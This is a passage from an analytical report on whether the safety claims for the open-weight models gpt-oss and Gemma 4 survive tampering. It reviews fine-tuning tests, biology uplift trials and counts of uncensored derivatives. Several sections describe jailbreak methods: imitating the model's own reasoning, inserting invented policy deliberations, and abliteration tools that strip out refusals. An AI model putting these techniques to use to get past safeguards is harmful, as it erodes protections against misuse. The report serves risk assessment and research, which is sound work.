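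Casper and colleagues also find that the field has no standard way to test what a model can do after tampering. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and it makes gpt-oss easier to check than Gemma. An outsider who fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b can compare the result with OpenAI's worst case, but Google has published no such figure for Gemma.

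The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of protections against the misuse of open models a "key evidence gap". It cites OpenAI's fine-tuning result for gpt-oss, then notes that testers still struggle to measure how robust safeguards are. Because this doubt is mainly about safeguards, METR's complaint about the unpublished criteria for High is more relevant to OpenAI's claims about capability.

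Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to join the July letter. He writes that whether open models pose extra risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei is writing about open weights in general, and his company sells closed models. (Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open ones.)

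#### The call for reproducible safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford (2026) propose a rule for claims that outsiders can't check. They argue that AI research has its standards backwards, which they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report an ordinary benchmark score often release enough material for others to repeat the test, but developers who say a model is safe enough to release usually don't.

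They want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to make researchers list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. How strong a claim a paper could make would depend on who had access to that material:

| Access to the evidence | When it applies | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of misuse or other harm | A full empirical claim |
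| Controlled | Release would be risky, but a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the evidence | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Context only, and not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

Under this scheme, OpenAI's test scores would probably be treated differently from the conclusion it drew from them. SecureBio helped test the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so outsiders have seen at least part of the evidence for the scores. But not even METR saw the thresholds for High. OpenAI could therefore report that the model scored below experts at troubleshooting, but the conclusion "below High" would lack the support that Vishwarupe and colleagues require.

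The proposal is sensible but narrow. It would apply only to papers submitted to one conference, while developers publish most of their safety claims in model cards. It also covers only the claims a developer makes, so Google would have nothing to justify for Gemma 4. If the rule spread, some developers might find it easier to make no claim.

### The record counts against the claims, or their usefulness

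The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the safeguards on gpt-oss to fail almost at once. Within days of the release, he asked in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) whether anyone seriously believed the safety work would survive "two days of the internet working to remove it". He approves of OpenAI's decision to test fine-tuned copies and of its rule for releasing the model, which combined an absolute limit with a comparison to other open models. But like Wallace and colleagues, he worries that small advances could add up to a dangerous model.

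Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests. Greenblatt nevertheless saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High. That seriously qualifies OpenAI's finding that the model was below the threshold, but it also means he thought the finding was probably right. Even with that risk, he thought the release made the world safer on balance.

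Casper and colleagues give the technical case for expecting more from attackers. They report that the best methods for making a model resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by other researchers. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. They add that a small amount of fine-tuning or longer reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities. OpenAI mostly used one method, reinforcement learning, while Casper and colleagues list several others that researchers have barely tested, such as merging two models or editing their internal workings. They do not say that any of these has taken gpt-oss over the High threshold.

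Another objection is that the thresholds miss much of what can go wrong. In cyber, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their operations, which they distinguish from using a model as a coding assistant. A model could therefore make many ordinary criminals more productive and still be well below High. Mowshowitz objects mainly because he worries that rival developers, especially in China, will catch up faster by training their own models on the output of gpt-oss, a risk the thresholds don't cover.

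These critics question how much comfort anyone should take from OpenAI's claims, but they don't refute the claims themselves. None of them says that events since August 2025 have shown that gpt-oss-120b has High capability, and Mowshowitz and Greenblatt wrote too early to know. There is no comparable case against Gemma 4. Critics can object to the missing evidence, but there is no explicit threshold claim for them to refute.

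### Where the readings part

**Lost refusals.** If "safe" means "will refuse", every uncensored version counts against the developer, but none counts against OpenAI's fine-tuning claim, which already assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. Lost refusals matter more for the default-model claim, because refusals lowered one of that model's biology scores, and for Gemma 4, because its published safety evidence is mostly about policy violations.

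**Elicitation in biology.** OpenAI's finding depended heavily on the model's weakness at troubleshooting. If outsiders have trained that weakness away, the finding is seriously weakened. If they have only made the model answer written questions more fluently, they have mostly repeated what OpenAI already found. There may be few such attempts to learn from, because the work takes specialist knowledge and those best able to do it have good reasons not to publish the details.

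OpenAI had more room for error in cyber, but outsiders also have more ways to improve on its tests. They can try the tools and multi-agent set-ups that OpenAI left out and check the results on harmless targets. The readings differ over what those results would mean. Finding one software flaw with a person's help is useful to an attacker, but it is far less than the automated operations that worry OpenAI.

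The supportive reading assumes that serious misuse would have come to light. A large disaster would, but investigators might never learn which model the attacker had run on a private computer, and failed attempts could go unnoticed. The Microsoft letter concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Yet it also asks that protections follow demonstrated harms, and a harm that nobody can trace to a model is hard to demonstrate.

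**Time.** The gpt-oss weights haven't changed since release, but the tools and methods around them have improved. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues. Newer open models are already close behind the frontier in cyber. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as the strongest models from four months earlier. That result doesn't measure gpt-oss itself, but it affects how long a comparison from August 2025 remains useful.

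### What would contradict each claim

OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss-120b would fail for different reasons:

| Claim | What would contradict it | What would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| The default model is below High in all three categories | The released model reaches High in biology and chemistry, cyber or self-improvement | Only a fine-tuned copy reaches High |
| Fine-tuning does not bring it to High in biology and chemistry or cyber | A copy modified within the assumed budget reaches High in either | The copy refuses nothing but is no more capable |
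| Its release does not significantly advance biological capability in open models | It clearly beats the other open models of August 2025 when testers give them all the same training and tools | Later open models overtake it |

If the default model reached High in biology or cyber, the fine-tuning claim would also fail, since an attacker could start from that model. But a fine-tuned model could reach High even if the default model didn't.

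OpenAI asks whether adversarial actors "could" fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High, but answers that the model "did not reach" High in OpenAI's own tests. Read literally, that answer describes one experiment and would still be true if someone else later succeeded. But OpenAI used the result to justify an irreversible release, so it is fairer to judge the claim by whether adversarial actors could reach High.

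In biology, the best evidence against the claim would be a controlled trial in which novices with a modified gpt-oss did much better than novices with ordinary sources, on harmless laboratory tasks similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative. A modified copy that beat the experts on both troubleshooting tests would be a strong warning, though people could still dispute what the result meant because OpenAI has not published its criteria. In cyber, the clearest evidence would be a modified copy that completed realistic attacks from start to finish without help.

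The claim about other open models depends on the word "significantly", which OpenAI does not define. Mowshowitz thought one of the same biology results showed "a potentially substantial jump". He also points out that gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, an advantage that test scores don't capture. David Manheim, whom he quotes, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than the models other providers already offered without monitoring. But Manheim added that those models could already enable bioterrorism. If he is right on both counts, OpenAI's claim about marginal risk is true but gives little reassurance about absolute risk.

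For Gemma 4, the closest equivalent would be a finding that one of the models, modified or not, had reached a Critical Capability Level, which would contradict the inference from Gemini's test results. A modified Gemma that outperformed Gemini 3 Pro on a dangerous task would also undermine that inference, even if it stayed below the threshold.

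## Jailbreaks and versions with the refusals removed

### The first weeks of gpt-oss

The day after OpenAI released gpt-oss, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had got past its refusals. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) describes his screenshots, which show the models giving instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Pliny used an elaborate prompt of a kind that had worked on earlier OpenAI models. By Gülen's account, he had been jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. The screenshots are evidence that the models answered, but they don't establish whether the answers were correct, and Gülen doesn't report that anyone checked.

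Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and called it "exceptionally robust" to black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send prompts. But by imitating the model's own written reasoning, with enough rewording and retries, they got an answer to every request they tried by hand. In an automated run with eight wordings of each request, the success rate was about 85%.

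So most single attempts to jailbreak gpt-oss-20b failed, but people who kept trying succeeded. The 85% also reflects lenient scoring. Roe and colleagues counted any non-trivial harmful information as a success, and they say the figure would have been much lower if they had required detailed answers without disclaimers.

Many of the answers were structured and detailed, but the model's reasoning often included a plan to keep the reply short, and its attempts at explicit sexual content turned into nonsense. Roe and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had filtered such material out of the training data. If so, a jailbreak can't bring it out, because the model never learned it. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous biology, but a test on sexual content doesn't measure how well that worked.

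Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, first tried jailbreak prompts, found them ineffective, and then changed the weights of gpt-oss-20b. According to VentureBeat (2025), he published the result, gpt-oss-20b-base, less than two weeks after the original's release. He retrained a small part of the model on ordinary web text to restore the behaviour of a base model, which only continues a text and has not yet learned how to answer questions or when to refuse. He chose the training so that the model would learn nothing new. His version gives instructions that the original refuses to give, for example on building a weapon. It lost some quality on reasoning tasks, and it sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot in an assistant-style conversation.

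### OpenAI's red-teaming challenge

OpenAI also invited the public to attack gpt-oss-20b to find its faults, a practice called red-teaming. The challenge opened on release day with a $500,000 prize fund and took entries until 26 August (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). More than 5,900 people in over 600 teams took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by the participant ndurner, describes the closing workshop, where fifteen of the prize-winning and commended teams presented their work. The entry ndurner liked best got past the refusals by adding invented deliberations about policy to the request. The team then examined the model's internal activity and found that it processed the invented text much like its own reasoning. Roe and colleagues had found something similar, and MCML describes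 a top-20 entry that also dealt with weaknesses in reasoning-based safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to reason about policy before it answers, and attackers could imitate that reasoning.

The same trick worked on o4-mini, a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers could study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones. This is a risk of releasing weights, but neither company's thresholds cover it.

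The challenge has little bearing on whether gpt-oss is below High. OpenAI asked for new kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks, not for evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen. The challenge also covered only the smaller model. One of the ten winners, the company Holistic AI, concluded that developers need to govern whole systems of AI agents, not just the models inside them.

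### How well the refusals hold

OpenAI claimed only that the gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. Later tests mostly fit that claim. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried a common jailbreaking technique on American and Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests and DeepSeek R1-0528 with 94%. The 8% is a figure for the group of four American models, which included gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models.

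The networking company Cisco tested gpt-oss in 2026 and separated single prompts from conversations in which the attacker can adjust the request after each reply:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with one prompt | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |

Cisco sells software that guards AI models, so it has an interest in showing that they need guarding. But its results match those of Roe and colleagues on the main point, that attackers succeed more often when they keep trying. An attacker with a private copy of gpt-oss can have a script reword a request for as long as it takes.

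### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

By the time Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, removing refusals had become much easier. The usual method is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals and needs no conventional retraining. It required some knowledge of how language models work internally until late 2025, when a developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, published a free tool that automates it. Weidmann says he removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Another developer released uncensored versions of all four original sizes within about two days, according to gustipardo's *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*.

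The investigation also covered Gemma 3, then more than a year old. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, put harmful requests to a modified version. It answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. These responses are clear evidence that the refusals were gone. They don't contradict Google's finding that Gemma 3 had little knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, because the newspaper doesn't report that an expert judged the chlorine answer useful.

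Google's newer refusal training may have made refusals somewhat harder to remove, but the evidence is mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) applied several removal methods to older and newer models from the same families, including Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and tested them on 972 harmful requests. After the older type of edit, Gemma 4 kept more of its refusals than Gemma 2 did, but the whole increase came from requests for malicious code. On public sets of harmful requests, Gemma 4 kept fewer. One simple method left Gemma 4 refusing more than before. Young gave each method a fixed and fairly small search budget, so these results don't measure what a patient attacker could do. Someone who downloads a copy with the refusals already removed doesn't need to use these methods.

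### Counting the modified versions

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count, covering Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It finds 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Producers made about 89 originals a month before Weidmann's tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards.

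Google's Gemma family accounts for 17% of the uncensored models derived from Western ones, or roughly a tenth of all uncensored models. This is about what its popularity would predict, since *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Gemma also accounts for about 10% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face, most of which have nothing to do with refusals. The match is only approximate because the two counts treat repackaged copies differently. Llama, Gemma and Mistral together make up 84% of the Western total, which leaves at most 16% for gpt-oss and all other Western families combined. When the count of uncensored models ended, gpt-oss had been out for only seven months and Gemma 4 had not been released.

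These numbers are rough. 10a Labs had an AI model classify the repositories without human checks and did not measure its error rate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by March 2025, more than three times as many as 10a Labs' originals, though over a different period. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made over 3,500 models with his tool by May 2026, but 10a Labs' monthly rate implies only about 1,500 new originals by all methods in the tool's first four and a half months. He may be counting repackaged copies as well.

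Download counts are even harder to interpret. Weidmann claims 13 million downloads for models made with his tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 per uncensored model, but a few popular models raise that average. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric".

The original models are widely used. Interconnects estimates that by the end of 2025 the two gpt-oss models together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models combined. An early tally on Hugging Face showed 2 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b and 430,000 for gpt-oss-120b, plus nearly 1.5 million for three repackaged copies of the smaller model. Early users therefore mostly chose gpt-oss-20b, for which OpenAI published no fine-tuning results.

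Takedowns don't reduce the supply much. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs says copies of those models are still available elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six of the uncensored models as breaching its content policy, and flagging a model doesn't remove it.

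### What removal costs in ability

Producers choose the label "uncensored" themselves, and it often exaggerates how compliant a model is. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. Producers tend to test their models by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases, but a reply can contain none of those phrases and still be useless.

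Young reviews several experiments on this difference between compliance and competence. In one, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Other researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics, so that the answers given after a jailbreak would be safe to grade. They found that some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. None of these figures is for gpt-oss or Gemma.

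Removing a model's refusals doesn't always make it less capable. When Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of gpt-oss-120b before release, its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They had OpenAI's training tools, while a hobbyist with an automated tool may do more damage without noticing. Such tools try to limit how much an edit changes the model, but Young found that a measure they use for this doesn't limit how much ability the model loses. Many uncensored copies are therefore probably somewhat less capable than the originals, but a skilled attacker can avoid most of that loss.

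### What lost refusals prove

Jailbreaks and uncensored versions prove very little about OpenAI's fine-tuning claim, because OpenAI had removed the refusals itself. An uncensored gpt-oss-120b is weaker than the version OpenAI tested, which also had a browser and extra biology training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats tests like OpenAI's as necessary, because a worst-case assessment of open weights has to consider malicious fine-tuning.

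OpenAI's claim about the default model is slightly easier to challenge, because a jailbreak may get it to answer biology questions that it refused in testing. But the fine-tuned copy did answer those questions, and OpenAI still judged it to be below High. If that judgement was right, a jailbroken gpt-oss-120b is below High too.

The evidence is weaker for Gemma 4 than for gpt-oss, because Google's policy-violation results describe the model as released, and someone who wants help with an attack will use a version with the refusals removed. Most people presumably still run the original, since Weidmann's 13 million downloads cover every model family, while Google claims a billion downloads for Gemma alone. Google's results are therefore still informative about content harms in everyday use, but much less so about catastrophic risk, where a handful of determined users matter more than the typical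 user.

The case for refusals as a barrier to unskilled users is weaker now than it was in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices. But a novice no longer has to remove anything, because somebody else has already done it and compressed the resulting model to fit on a laptop. The Irish Times quotes Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor at the University of Chicago, as saying that stripping out safety features once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person.

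The comparison with Gemini is therefore the main evidence that Gemma 4 is below Google's thresholds, though none of this shows that Gemma 4 is dangerous.

### Has anyone added dangerous skill?

A derivative that had gained dangerous ability would challenge OpenAI more seriously than one that had lost its refusals. The derivatives described above gained no such ability. Morris trained his model to unlearn a style of answering, and abliteration only suppresses a behaviour.

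OpenAI has published its own derivatives, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which sort content according to a written policy. Cisco found both of them easier to jailbreak than the models they came from. OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests on them, reasoning that the earlier results still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible, but it implies that the earlier results might not apply to a derivative trained on such data, and outside developers who publish such derivatives have no obligation to test them.

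There are some signs that people try. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers have fine-tuned numerous open models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, but doesn't say how many of each. 10a Labs counted 178 datasets it classed as malicious and 547 merges, which combine an uncensored model with others, sometimes to improve its reasoning. A merge could in principle be both more compliant and more capable than the original gpt-oss or Gemma, but 10a Labs did not test them. Some developers also train open models for security work, which matters for the cyber claim. In biology, anyone who had added the missing troubleshooting skill might well have kept the model private.

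Testing the copies that people download would answer much of this. A laboratory with the right expertise could run OpenAI's protocol-troubleshooting tests, with the same human baselines, on the most popular uncensored versions of gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, and on any merges built from them. If the gpt-oss copies scored no higher than OpenAI's fine-tuned model, OpenAI's worst-case estimate would have held through the first year of public tampering. If any scored clearly higher, OpenAI would have underestimated what others could do with the weights. For Gemma 4, even one published score would help, and Google could produce it without making another uncensored version, since such copies already exist.

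## Outside tests of biological and chemical capability

Measuring what a model can do in biology after its refusals are removed takes expert-written questions, human baselines and sometimes a laboratory. Few outsiders have tried, though removing the refusals can take minutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Outsiders have published automated tests of gpt-oss-120b, but there appears to be no public expert red-teaming of it in biology or chemistry, and no trial in which novices used it. Gemma 4 doesn't seem to have any outside capability scores in either field.

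### gpt-oss-120b against the experts

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has the fullest set of scores. Meta tested gpt-oss-120b as one of three comparison models while deciding whether to release CWM, its own open coding model. It used the released version of gpt-oss-120b at the highest reasoning setting, without further fine-tuning. The model had no browser or other tools in the tests below.

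| Test | Subject | Experts | gpt-oss-120b | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Problems in virology experiments | 22% | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory work | 33% | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding the mistake that would ruin an experiment | Not given | 25.0% | 17.7% |
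| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Protocols for harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents | Not given | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| WMDP-Bio | Background knowledge relevant to biological weapons | Not given | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| WMDP-Chem | Background knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Not given | 73.3% | 76.5% |

SecureBio helped develop the first three tests and ran versions of them on OpenAI's fine-tuned copy before release. Even without fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b beat the expert scores on all three by more than the margins of error, which were 6 to 9 points.

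These results are less alarming given that OpenAI judged o3 to be below High even though it had also beaten most of the company's expert baselines. OpenAI's case depended on weak troubleshooting, and Meta found some of the same weakness. All four models scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, and gpt-oss-120b found the fatal mistake in a BioLP-Bench protocol only a quarter of the time. But gpt-oss-120b did well on the virology test, which also covers troubleshooting, so the weakness may depend on the kind of problem or how the question is asked.

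Refusals barely affected these scores. gpt-oss-120b refused at most 3 to 4% of the questions on Meta's two biology tests and fewer on the WMDP sets. A copy modified not to refuse would probably score about the same, though one with a browser or extra biology training might do better.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes gpt-oss-120b in a larger comparison of 13 open models, most of them newer. Reflection AI also used the released version at its highest reasoning setting and ran each test three times. On SecureBio's multiple-choice tests, it gave credit only when a model picked every correct statement and no wrong ones. All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, and on molecular biology. gpt-oss-120b did not get the top score on any of the biology tests.

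Reflection AI also set two DNA-design tasks relevant to misuse, each covering only ten DNA sequences, in which the models could run code and use specialist software. On the easier task, 11 of the 13 models solved every sequence at least once in three attempts, while the best model on the harder task, Kimi K3, averaged only 46.2%. One of the three models that graded the harder task was gpt-oss-120b, so it helped grade its own answers.

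A separate test, BioTIER, measures whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the 398 high-risk requests, behind only Reflection AI's own Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. gpt-oss-120b is cautious by the standards of open models, but it still gave a substantive answer to more than a third of these requests without a jailbreak. An incomplete or wrong answer counts as substantive, and some of the requests concern legitimate research that others could exploit. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models and finds that the most cautious refused almost everything and that no open-weight model came close.

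Meta and Reflection AI both tested gpt-oss-120b to show that their own models would add little to the risk from models already available. They had no reason to understate its abilities, since a strong gpt-oss-120b made their own releases look safer. But neither company was trying to find the limit of what gpt-oss-120b could do. Meta says it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, whereas OpenAI had assumed that such a user would be.

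The comparisons also show that gpt-oss is becoming part of the baseline for later releases. Meta's scores don't settle OpenAI's claim about marginal risk. gpt-oss-120b led the other models by 13 points in virology, but OpenAI hadn't used any of those models in its own comparison with open models.

### The evidence on Gemma

Neither company included a Gemma model. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) covers Gemma 2 and the small Gemma 4 E2B, but it studies how deeply refusals are rooted in a model's internal activity, not how much biology the model knows. The researchers trained a tool to detect biological hazards in Gemma 4's internal activity, but acknowledge that they haven't validated it for that purpose.

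The one relevant chemistry result comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which tested Gemma 2 27B among other models and reports that further training can make open models more capable at harmful chemistry tasks. A modified Gemma may therefore be more capable than the original. The result doesn't show that Gemma 2 reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and it is weak evidence about Gemma 4, which is two generations newer.

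### The laboratory trial

A high score on a written test doesn't establish that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but the only other instruction they received was the goal of each task.

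The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On individual tasks, the group with language models did somewhat better. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks,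 so it carries less weight than the main result.

If 20 in 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 would do so with a language model, with an interval of 15 to 52. The trial is therefore consistent with language models slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate. For the core sequence as a whole, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success; Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish.

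#### What the trial implies for gpt-oss

The participants had access to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. None of them used gpt-oss or Gemma. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off.

The trial is still somewhat relevant to gpt-oss because, in OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was on the whole no more capable in biology than o3. If novices gain little from o3 and several other strong models, they should gain little from gpt-oss-120b either. gpt-oss also can't read images, and 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images for help. A firm null result would therefore have supported OpenAI's fine-tuning claim with evidence from people working in a laboratory instead of from written questions.

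But the result isn't firm, and the inference from it has gaps. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss specially for biology, whereas the participants' models had no such training. Many participants also may not have used the models as effectively as possible, and those who used them more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and cite OpenAI's gpt-oss paper for the phrase.

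Results differ for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to solve problems on screen. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Language models can answer questions and write plans, but laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. If the same is true of gpt-oss, it could help a novice a good deal with planning but much less with carrying out the plan. OpenAI doesn't specify in its public criteria for High how much help of each kind would count.

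### Trials that grade plans

In some studies, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it, but nobody carries it out. The largest is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It tested 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The biology participants, for example, had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field.

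The researchers divided participants into three groups. One planned with ordinary internet search, another planned with the language model, and the third planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This let them measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones had involved the model.

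Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale, and both improvements had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures.

Only the radiological plans met this rule. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, although experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as equal to expert instruction or better. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their science. Under this rule, a model could help people considerably with one kind of plan and still be found to provide "no material uplift".

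Gupta and colleagues tested a single unnamed frontier model before its release, so their study provides no direct evidence about gpt-oss or Gemma. They give no indication that the model was open, and they responded to the radiological result partly by updating a content moderation system, which suggests the model was hosted.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller planning trial with open models. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. Kimi K3 outscored gpt-oss-120b on both of Reflection AI's general biology tests, so the trial is weak indirect evidence that gpt-oss-120b wouldn't help most novices much either.

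Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial can't establish that. It had no internet-only group for comparison, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. When a weapon could kill many people, the occasional user who makes substantial progress matters more than the median user.

### Can an attacker restore filtered knowledge?

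OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and did not try to put that material back in its fine-tuning test. If an attacker could do so with few resources and gain much from it, OpenAI's worst-case estimate would be too low.

The main evidence that such filtering lasts comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text on dual-use biology (biology useful for both research and weapons) from its models' training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), whereas refusal training usually fails much sooner.

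Later work on models trained on genetic or protein sequences is less encouraging. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may survive in these models despite data filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. A 2026 follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reports that further training on the excluded protein families restored almost all of the filtered models' lost performance, though larger models needed more computing. These results may not carry over to gpt-oss, which is trained on ordinary text.

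The findings are mostly compatible. *Deep Ignorance* found that recovering filtered knowledge takes much more effort than undoing refusals, and the protein study also found that recovery takes some effort. Neither found that filtering makes recovery impossible. The main disagreement is over whether the effort required would stop a serious attacker.

The computing needed to fine-tune a model on 300 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, probably wouldn't stop the attacker OpenAI imagined. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly 80,000 times as many. Someone with a seven-figure computing budget could afford many times the study's amount of fine-tuning, even if a model as large as gpt-oss-120b needed more than the models it tested. Finding and selecting the right texts might be harder than paying for the computing.

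The attacker might not gain much from restoring the filtered-out texts, since Wallace and colleagues found no sign that the filtering had made gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini. Restoring them would be most worrying if it improved the model's troubleshooting, but no one, including OpenAI, has published a test of that.

### What would settle the question

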